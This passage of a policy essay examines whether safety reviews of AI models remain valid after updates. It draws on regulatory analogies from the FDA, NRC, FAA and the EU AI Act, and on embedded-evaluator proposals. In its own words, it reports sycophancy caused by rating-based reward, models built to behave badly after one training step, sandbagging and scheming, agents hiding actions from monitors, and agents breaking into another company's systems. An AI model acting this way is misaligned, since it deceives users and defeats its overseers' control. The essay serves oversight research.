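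In the first harness, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself as the game continues. The second uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The amount of reasoning mattered much less with the second harness. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with OpenAI's features. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

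Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other harness shows what Astra can do with software its developer built for it. Reporters confused the two. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness.

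A new harness can clearly make a task possible that looked too hard, though puzzle games are not dangerous and a harness may make less difference to other tasks. More computing can also make such tasks possible. When AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of the six longest cybersecurity tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time as well. In the network attack, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. A customer who spends more than the testers did may therefore get abilities that the testers never saw, even with the same checkpoint.

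### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of an ordinary update going wrong is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version had done well in the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the other results.

The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could clearly see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began returning everyone to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

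OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy under control. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

This strongly supports the third premise, because OpenAI was making a routine improvement and expected the effects to be subtle. But the case also shows a mistake in the fourth premise. OpenAI did repeat its tests on the new version, and they found nothing wrong because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. A few days of public use revealed more than those tests had. Repeating a review reveals only the kinds of fault it is designed to find. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural faults as a reason to stop a launch.

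### The 2023 study of GPT-4

An earlier, better-known example is weaker. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in their first results, the March version correctly identified 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers and the June version only 2.4 per cent. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

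All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a further test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was not. Neither version had really checked whether the numbers were prime. The model's usual answer had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

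The researchers then added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test. The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The March version of GPT-4 probably did better on this test than on the critics' test because many of the added numbers were easy. The critics had excluded any number with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many would have been even.

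Nobody uses these versions as frontier models any more, and the percentages are only of historical interest. The critics' distinction between ability and behaviour is still useful. They argued that a model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, and much of its behaviour from cheaper training that developers repeat often. If that were still true, findings about ability would hold for much longer than findings about behaviour, but the two Mythos checkpoints suggest that reviewers should no longer count on this.

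### Claims with a safety margin

One reply to the third premise is to make a claim that would still hold after a moderate change to the software. Suppose testers remove a model's safeguards and give it the best harness they can build, with far more computing power than customers are likely to buy. If it completes only 5 of the 32 steps in AISI's network attack, a small update is unlikely to let it complete all 32. The reviewers can then conclude that neither this model nor a slightly better one could carry out the attack unaided.

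Anthropic sometimes reports evidence of this kind. For some dangerous abilities, its card for Opus 4.7 gives the highest score from several internal checkpoints, including versions without safeguards. The highest score is the right one to use to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though Abraham and Bucknall make a fair point about traceability when they note that not all of these scores come from the released product.

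The margin is reliable only if the testers have tried hard enough to get a high score from the model. Someone who tested Astra with the Standard harness at its low setting would have got 17.5 per cent and might have thought the benchmark was well beyond Astra's ability. A reviewer should also give the margin an expiry date, since anyone may build a better harness after the model is released.

This reply works for models that are clearly below a danger threshold, but that describes fewer frontier models than it used to. OpenAI has already placed Astra at the highest level of its own cybersecurity scale. Such a model's safety depends on its safeguards, which the developer can change without retraining it. A safety margin is also hard to define for a fault like sycophancy, because there is no stronger version of the test for the model to pass.

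Margins matter less when the finding is that a model is dangerous, because such a finding will usually hold for longer than a finding that the model is safe. After AISI showed that the early Mythos checkpoint could take over a simulated network, there was little reason to expect a later checkpoint to have lost that ability.

### Cheaper repeat tests

Outside testers often struggle to complete even one review. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days before the release, got four, and reduced the scope of its work. A full review after every update would be unrealistic, so reviewers need a faster method.

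*RADE* (2026), a paper on safer ways to run language models, recommends testing every update on two sets of requests. The first set stays the same, so that testers can compare versions. The second is new each time. For the fixed set, the paper suggests recording what each version did with a request, for instance whether it answered, declined to answer or passed the request to a person. The testers then calculate the share of requests for which the outcome changed:

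D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) are the outcomes with the old and new versions. If the outcome changes for 12 of 300 requests, D is 4 per cent, and someone only has to read those 12 to see whether the new outcomes are better. A developer could run this test automatically within hours of an update.

The test misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same, a serious limitation that the paper acknowledges. The sycophantic GPT-4o still answered people's questions, so D could have been close to zero while the answers became much worse. Testers therefore also need to score the content of the answers.

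When software changes, testing it with new requests matters as much as repeating the fixed ones. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, using software that evolves more effective prompts. Attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another. Against Gemma 4, old attacks succeeded between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent of the time, while attacks developed for that model succeeded 12.3 per cent of the time. Testers who only repeated their old attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk. The study also suggests that newer models are not always safer, since attacks succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time against Gemma 3 but 19.0 per cent against Gemma 2. However, it had only three runs per model, too few to establish that difference, and new generations differ more than ordinary updates do.

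A fixed test also becomes less reliable when developers use it too often. If a company tries ten versions of an update and releases the one with the best safety score, some of that score is luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help improve themselves, therefore recommends evaluating a new version separately from the scores used to select it. An outside tester with a private set of requests would be well placed to do this.

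Outsiders can run many of these tests through the ordinary customer interface, without the developer's help. Their main obstacle may be legal. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith in the public interest.

Tests that take few resources to run are good at detecting changes in known behaviour, so the fourth premise is too strong as stated. They are much less likely to reveal a new dangerous ability, because somebody first has to think of a test for it. Their best use may be to show when a fuller review is needed.

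### Predicting what a change will affect

Reviewers can sometimes work out which findings a change could affect. If a developer relaxes a filter, the old measurement of what the model can do without filters still holds, and only the tests of the filter need repeating. If the developer gives the model a web browser, reviewers should repeat the tests of any ability that a browser might improve. Reviewers need an accurate description of the change to make these judgements, but outsiders rarely receive one.

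Such reasoning is less reliable when several changes are made together, as they were in GPT-4o. The survey of self-improving systems recommends testing the complete configuration the developer intends to release, including its memory and its rules for using tools.

New training is the hardest change to analyse. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee how it will behave after even one small update, because two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond very differently to the same training.

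Two models that behave identically can behave differently after the same further training, as a toy example shows. Each model multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. Both weights are 1 in model A, while model B's are 10 and 0.1. Both models return exactly the number they receive, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the other one. Suppose one training step reduces each weight by 1 per cent of the other weight. Model A's weights both become 0.99, and it now multiplies its input by about 0.98. Model B's first weight hardly changes, but its second falls from 0.1 to zero, so the model now returns zero for any input. Language models have billions of weights, so many more such differences are possible.

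Bakman and colleagues also built language models with this weakness, training them to behave well at first and badly after one further training step on harmless data. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed badly after that step. Larger models could contain more hidden bad behaviour.

These models were deliberately made to fail, so the experiments do not show that ordinary models are as fragile. The proof shows only what *can* happen, and most updates may be harmless. But Bakman and colleagues cite other research in which further training on a few harmful examples removed a model's safety training, and even harmless data weakened it. Reviewers should therefore not assume that a finding about safeguards will survive new training, however small the developer says the change is.

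The proof applies to people who can only test a model from outside, but someone with access to the weights can do more. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a model that meets some requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on a task. They calculate a region around its current weights in which any set of weights would still meet the requirement. The developer can train the model on anything and, if the new weights land outside the region, move them to the nearest point inside it. The developer doesn't need to test that requirement again, although the guarantee allows for a small chance that the original test sample was unrepresentative.

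This is the most direct answer to the fourth premise, but it is far from practical for frontier models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated it on small models and narrow tasks, such as recognising images and classifying hate speech. If the safe region is tiny, the developer can hardly change the model. A formula must also be able to score the requirement, which is much easier for accuracy on a fixed task than for a tendency to deceive. And the guarantee covers only changes to the weights, so it would not have helped predict what a new harness did for Astra.

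## Approving changes in advance

Nobody can yet calculate a safe region for a frontier model, within which developers could update it without another review. Regulators of medical devices, reactors, aircraft and vehicles have a more practical method. They cannot re-examine a product every time its maker alters it, so they decide in advance which changes the maker may make on its own, what it must check first, and which changes need new approval.

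### The FDA's plans for AI devices

Many medical devices use AI software, for example to find abnormalities on a scan. Retraining the software on new patients' data may make it more accurate or less accurate, so a company would normally need the FDA's permission for each significant update. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The company may then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly.

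The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan for an AI device should have three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. The first describes each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The agency recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the software, and releasing the update. It states the result that each change must achieve before release. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will deal with the risks.

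The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application and must be satisfied with every change in it. If the company does not fix faults in the plan, the agency can still approve the device once the company withdraws the plan.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The company wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained software passes, the company updates the label, informs users and files the test records without the FDA examining the results first.

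Comparing each update with the original device prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose the original detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose two points and leave the device detecting 80 per cent. If it compares each version with the original, the figure should stay at or above 88 per cent. Section 515C contains a similar protection. A company that seeks clearance for a new device because it is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under a plan.

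A plan is also legally binding. A company that departs from it is generally selling a device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop the sales.

### Changes that need a new application

A change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and usually within the same medical conditions and group of patients. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not give a company unrestricted permission to let software learn by itself or to replace the model. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, but suggests that companies set clear limits on how far those updates can go.

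Another of the agency's examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The plan for this software allows the company to support more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The company could not add a heat-sensing camera, because the plan does not mention one. It also could not offer the software directly to patients, who might misunderstand the results in ways the company had not considered.

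Even a listed change can need a new application if the company doesn't test it as planned. In an example about software that recommends ventilator settings, the company retrains the model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also says that under the 2025 guidance, a company needs a new application if a change is missing from the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or criteria.

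In a second version of the intensive care story, the example closest to frontier AI, the retrained software can unexpectedly predict that a patient will become unstable. The company would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. The maker of such a narrow device can leave an unexpected ability off the label, but a chatbot's users can find and use a new ability whether or not the developer mentions it. A plan for a chatbot would therefore have to cover what the model can do as well as what the developer claims it can do.

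### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA approved a plan for changes along with the original device, and the maker later updated the diagnostic model under that plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the final test. The maker also had to check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

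Each condition deals with a different way an update could look better than it is. Software can recognise patients it saw in training, and a good overall score can hide a decline for a small group. But the original targets are a minimum, so an update that meets them could still be less accurate overall than the version it replaces.

Most AI devices do not change in this way. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and that companies generally lock them after authorisation. It also points out that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot detect a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

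The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the results needed to pass, though companies may leave out trade secrets. The full test records for each update stay with the company. If the company later applies to make a different change, the agency wants to know how the device now performs, but does not intend to review the earlier updates again. The system therefore depends heavily on the quality of the first review, because a weak test in an approved plan could let through several bad updates.

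### Reactors, aircraft and vehicles

The US rule on changes to nuclear reactors sets criteria for when a change needs approval, instead of requiring a list of planned changes. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), an operator may alter its plant without approval unless the change requires an amendment to the licence's technical specifications or would have one of eight results. Four are more than minimal increases in the frequency of an accident, the consequences of an accident, the likelihood of a fault in safety equipment, and the consequences of such a fault. The other four are the possibility of a new type of accident, the possibility of an equipment fault with a new result, a change to a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and a departure from the method of analysis behind the safety case.

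Suppose an operator wants to replace its cooling pumps with a newer model that breaks down less often. If all the new pumps run the same control software, one error could stop them all at once, which could not happen with the old pumps. The operator would need approval because the change introduces a new kind of failure, even though each pump is more reliable.

The operator first decides whether a change needs approval. It must keep a written evaluation of each change, and the NRC (2001) requires this evaluation to explain why the operator did not need approval. The operator also sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. That interval may suit a reactor that runs for decades, but many AI models would be off the market before the first report.

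Under the rule, the operator compares each new change with a safety report that already includes its earlier changes, so a series of minimal increases in risk could add up. The technical specifications and the limits on the barriers restrict how far this can go. AI has few such fixed limits, so comparing each change with the version the reviewers examined, as in the FDA's example, would be safer.

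The eighth result in the reactor rule, a change to the method of analysis, would be a useful ground for requiring approval in AI, because a developer could make an update look harmless by switching to an easier test or a weaker harness. The reactor rule requires approval for such a change unless the new results are more conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose.

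Under section 21.93 of the US aviation regulations, a change to an aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. The manufacturer can get a minor change approved by a method that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts, before sending the agency any data. A major change needs supporting data and the agency's approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

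Under UN Regulation No. 156, an authority certifies a vehicle manufacturer's process for managing software updates, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses whether each update affects a system that the authority approved with the vehicle. An identification number links the vehicle's software to its approval. Abraham and Bucknall found that AI customers usually have no equivalent.

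| Product | What needs new approval | Who decides first | Who checks that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical device with a plan | A significant change that is not in the plan or fails its tests | The company | The FDA, which approved the plan and can act against departures from it |
| Nuclear reactor | A change with any of the eight results, or one that alters the technical specifications | The operator | The NRC, from written evaluations and regular reports |
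| Aircraft | A change with an appreciable effect on airworthiness | The manufacturer, by a method the FAA accepts | The FAA |
| Vehicle software | An update that affects an approved system | The manufacturer | The approval authority, which certifies the manufacturer's process |

In all four fields, the maker first decides whether a change is material, even though it would benefit from calling the change minor. Regulators accept this because they could not examine every change. In return, the maker must apply criteria it did not write alone and risks a penalty if an inspector later disagrees.

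### AI laws on modified models

The EU's AI Act has a version of the change plan for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, sometimes with an outside body. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines the term as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider described in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

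*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not say how much detail a provider must give when describing these changes. A provider might write only that it will retrain the system periodically to improve accuracy. The FDA would probably reject such a plan because it contains no test or required result, but it is unclear whether the plan would satisfy the Act. The Act's definition also has no direct equivalent in the EU's rules on medical devices, so a company may have to assess the same update separately under each set of rules.

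The Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that signs the EU's code of practice must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing per answer, new uses and serious incidents. If the company causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed model on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

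The code's test is whether the original argument still holds. This is sensible because a one-line change to a filter can undermine that argument, while a large change to the chatbot's tone may not. But the company applies the test to its own argument, and if it sees no problem, the AI Office may not hear of the change for months.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a report. Readers can compare the companies' criteria and notice if a company ignores its own, though no official has to approve the criteria beforehand.

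*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, gives a more concrete list. It suggests new tests when a model overtakes the previous best on general ability, when a released system changes significantly, and when outsiders discover a new way to get more out of a model or around its safeguards. Significant changes include new tools, training for a specialist field, a larger limit on how much text the model can read at once, and a service that lets customers train the model further.

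A change plan needs an expiry date and a duty to test again after an important outside discovery. Restricting the developer is not enough, because these discoveries can occur even when the developer has changed nothing.

The AI Security Institute also describes three levels of testing, which could make repeat tests practical. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, testers spend another one to two weeks exploring the model's full abilities and looking for new ways around its safeguards. Experts spend several weeks on the most serious cases. The institute considered it an open question how far the quick tests could stand in for the slower ones, which is a weakness in any plan that relies on automated tests.

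### A risk report that covers later models

Anthropic tried something like a change plan in its 2025 report on sabotage risk, the first that METR reviewed. Most of the evidence concerned Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic (2025) also claimed that the conclusion would hold for later models within a stated scope. The company listed 13 claims on which its argument depended, with examples of events that would cast doubt on each. Some of the examples had numbers:

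- A new model has at least five times as many practice attempts in reinforcement learning as the previous covered model.
- A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the tests of sabotage skills.
- A model works in a setting where one of the routes to sabotage clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.

Other examples concerned events outside the company, such as a credible report that a major government relied heavily on language models for important decisions.

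The central condition was that Anthropic would assess the behaviour and sabotage skills of every widely used new model. If a model was similar to Opus 4, Anthropic was allowed to repeat only some of the original tests. It did this for Opus 4.1, found no new reason for concern and judged that the report covered the model. METR agreed, partly because of information that Anthropic had redacted. METR also agreed that the risk would be low for other models within the scope.

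Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both already public when Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, fell outside its scope. Both models were better than Opus 4 at recognising tests, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic said the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them. It is encouraging that the company applied its conditions to its newest models and admitted that they failed. But the report was a pilot, and Anthropic's safety policy did not yet depend on it, so falling outside the scope did not stop a release. The scope also lasted for only one small upgrade.

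The weakest part is an exemption for small "patches". A newly trained model did not need the partial tests if the patch used less than 5 per cent of the computing in the original model's later training stage and Anthropic did not expect it to alter the model's behaviour. The amount of computing is easy to measure but does not indicate how much behaviour will change, and Anthropic says in the same report that a small amount of such training can significantly affect behaviour. The exemption therefore depends mostly on the company's expectation. OpenAI expected only subtle effects from its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

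According to its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic later promised a new sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. This promise is simpler to check than the 13 conditions, because outsiders can see whether a report exists. The Opus 4.6 report still makes one broad claim about the future. In METR's (2026) summary, any model that Anthropic trains with its current standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. That claim is much harder to apply than the 2025 conditions unless Anthropic says which changes to its practices would invalidate it.

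### An invented plan for a chatbot

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. Outside reviewers have examined version 1 of a chatbot that can search the web but cannot run code. For the next six months, the developer may make three kinds of change without a new review.

| Planned change | Limit on the change | Repeat test | Result required for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | Only the tone, length and layout of answers | 1,000 conversations in which the user is wrong or plans something rash, half of them new each time | With 95 per cent confidence, the share of answers that simply agree is less than 2 percentage points above version 1's |
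| A looser filter for computer security questions | Only the filter changes | 3,000 new requests for attack software, from a private set that outside testers hold | No working attack software gets through |
| Further training to correct factual errors | No training material on biology or computer security | Both tests above, and 50 attempts at a simulated 32-step network attack, with safeguards off and the best harness available | Both results above, and no attempt gets past step 10 |

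In the first test, version 1 simply agreed with the user in 40 of 1,000 conversations. A new version could do so in up to 45 and still pass. At 46, the data would no longer rule out a rise of two percentage points. If each version had only 200 conversations, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points, so a new version would fail even if its result were the same as the old one's.

The second test may be too strict. A clean run of 3,000 requests rules out a failure rate above about 0.1 per cent, but a filter with half that rate would fail about 78 per cent of such tests. With 30,000 requests, the plan could allow 20 failures and still rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent, and the same filter would pass about 92 per cent of the time. A larger test costs more, but it is fairer to the developer and no less safe for the public.

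The third change has the most tests because further training could affect almost anything. Version 1 never got past step 5 of the network attack, so the threshold at step 10 leaves room for a modest improvement. Testers could still miss a rare success in fifty attempts. If the retrained model passed step 10 in one attempt out of 20, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that they never saw it (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

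The developer compares every update with version 1 and publishes a dated list of updates and test results. If a released version later fails one of the tests, the developer restores the previous version. The FDA likewise asks device makers whether they have criteria for withdrawing an update.

The developer must also verify that its safeguards are running on all the traffic the plan covers, because retesting a filter is no use for traffic that never passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback on its models.

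Now suppose the developer wants the chatbot to write and run code and to work on a task for hours without supervision. Version 2 might pass every test in the table, since the first two cover only answers and the third already used a powerful harness. It would still need a new review, because a chatbot that acts by itself could delete a customer's files or send a message to the wrong person, and no test in the plan checks for such mistakes.

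### Effects that nobody listed

The main objection to such plans is that a change to a general-purpose model can have effects nobody could have listed beforehand. Software such as Fibresolve answers one question, so sensitivity and specificity describe most of what matters about an update, whereas people ask a chatbot about everything from tax to suicide. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, would have passed under a change plan based on the tests OpenAI had in early April 2025.

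The usual reply is that a plan can limit outcomes instead of changes, as the reactor rule does. The developer would only have to show that the updated chatbot stayed within agreed limits on behaviors such as flattery, dangerous help and deception. It would not have to predict that a new reward based on users' ratings would weaken an older safeguard.

With this approach, the developer no longer needs a complete list of changes, but it still needs a list of bad outcomes and a test for each. The reactor rule also covers new types of accident, and engineers can apply that part because they understand how a pump works and can trace what follows if it stops. An AI developer cannot trace the effects of new training this way, so it has to look for them, and it will mostly look where it already expects trouble.

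Still, a list of bad outcomes is easier to maintain than a list of changes. Developers keep inventing training methods, while harms such as deception and help with weapons stay on the list from one model to the next. The list also improves with experience. For example, any plan written after April 2025 can include a test for sycophancy.

A plan can also require review when test results are unexpected. Anthropic's 2025 report includes the case of a model whose skill at risky tasks peaks early in training and then slowly declines for no clear reason. Anthropic would investigate whether the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, even though a decline on a test of dangerous abilities would look reassuring. A chatbot plan could similarly suspend permission for further updates after any large, unexplained change in a test result, in either direction, until outsiders have examined it.

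The objection is weak against a plan for adjusting a filter, because testers know what the filter is supposed to stop. It is somewhat stronger for a system prompt, which can affect answers on any subject, but the developer can reverse a bad prompt quickly. It is strongest for new training. A plan for new training can shorten the next review by setting the tests and thresholds early, but the evidence does not yet justify skipping that review just because a patch is small.

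Enforcement is a separate weakness. A company that breaks an FDA plan is selling an illegal product, but an AI developer that broke a voluntary plan would risk only embarrassment, unless a contract or law required it to keep to the plan. Outsiders would also have to notice the breach, which is why, in the illustration, outside testers hold the private requests and the developer must publish each result.

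## Review that continues during development and use

Reviewers who examine a model just before its release cannot see the changes that follow, and a change plan covers only some of them. Their review may also come too late, because developers often use their most capable models internally long before selling them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.

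### What a check before release can find

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three main limits of testing only the final checkpoint. First, a model may do its worst damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to an alarm, and testers cannot learn about these from the model. Third, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes the tests less reliable.

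A check before release can still find many other faults.

| Risk | Can testers find it just before release? |
|---|---|
| A dangerous ability, such as attacking computer networks | Yes, with enough time and a good harness |
| Safeguards that are easy to defeat | Yes, for the configuration they test |
| Clumsy deception, or deception with readable reasoning | Often |
| Skilful deception with obscure reasoning | Probably not |
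| Gaps in the company's monitoring of its own agents | No, unless they can examine the monitoring |
| Harm during training or internal use | No, it has already happened |

The rows on deception follow Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which concerns "scheming", where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo reasons that testers would miss a scheming model only if two conditions held. The model would have to time its actions well enough to do nothing obviously wrong while people could still stop it. Its reasoning would also have to be too obscure for testers to predict its behavior in other situations.

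Outsiders who review a model's training might catch a deceptive tendency that is visible halfway through but hidden by the end. Apollo Research thinks this is likely, though it is very uncertain. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint research with OpenAI in which some relevant tendencies did change during training. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users had asked for. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to carry out such reviews. But METR also decided, for its own reasons, to assess the models that companies use internally.

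Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the decisions the developer made during development. The decisions matter because a series of sensible fixes can hide a problem. For example, a developer might notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. This may be reasonable once, but repeating it many times may amount to penalising the reasoning itself, the kind of pressure that METR asked Anthropic about in its first review.

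Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Reviewers can do this work while training continues, so it need not delay the release, but they would still have to check the final configuration.

### Designing an embedded assessment

An embedded assessment can give outsiders access to training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle beforehand.

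| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, the models' alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, continuously | Continuously |
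| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
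| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if nobody acts |

The recommendation about material changes most directly affects whether a review stays valid. Evaluators who already work inside the company can learn of a change when it happens, ask what it affects and repeat the relevant tests. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to give a specific reason if it refuses evaluators information.

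The first embedded assessments were much smaller than this. In the three-week assessment at Anthropic, one METR employee attacked part of the company's system for monitoring agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

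The OpenAI exercise also shows why a short visit is not enough. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's account of what had changed since July.

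For deception, Apollo would organise the work around the developer's own safety claims. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed method is for evaluators to try to verify or falsify each claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning an attempt by a model to undermine the company's control over it or its successors:

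1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator could test the claim about internal use by checking which agents the monitors covered, searching the logs for suspicious actions and finding out what staff did after each alarm. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim. But finding nothing would support it only if the monitors covered nearly all the agents and could recognise an attempt, so it is much weaker evidence if the company cannot detect subversive reasoning.

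This approach also makes it easier to see what a change affects. If the developer gives its agents new permissions, evaluators have to recheck internal use but usually not the training data. After further training, they have to reconsider all four claims. But as with a change plan, evaluators may overlook a danger that nobody listed. They also need time to investigate things they happen to notice, because being able to do so is one of the main advantages of working inside the company.

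AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, sets out what would make such work credible. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to host several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

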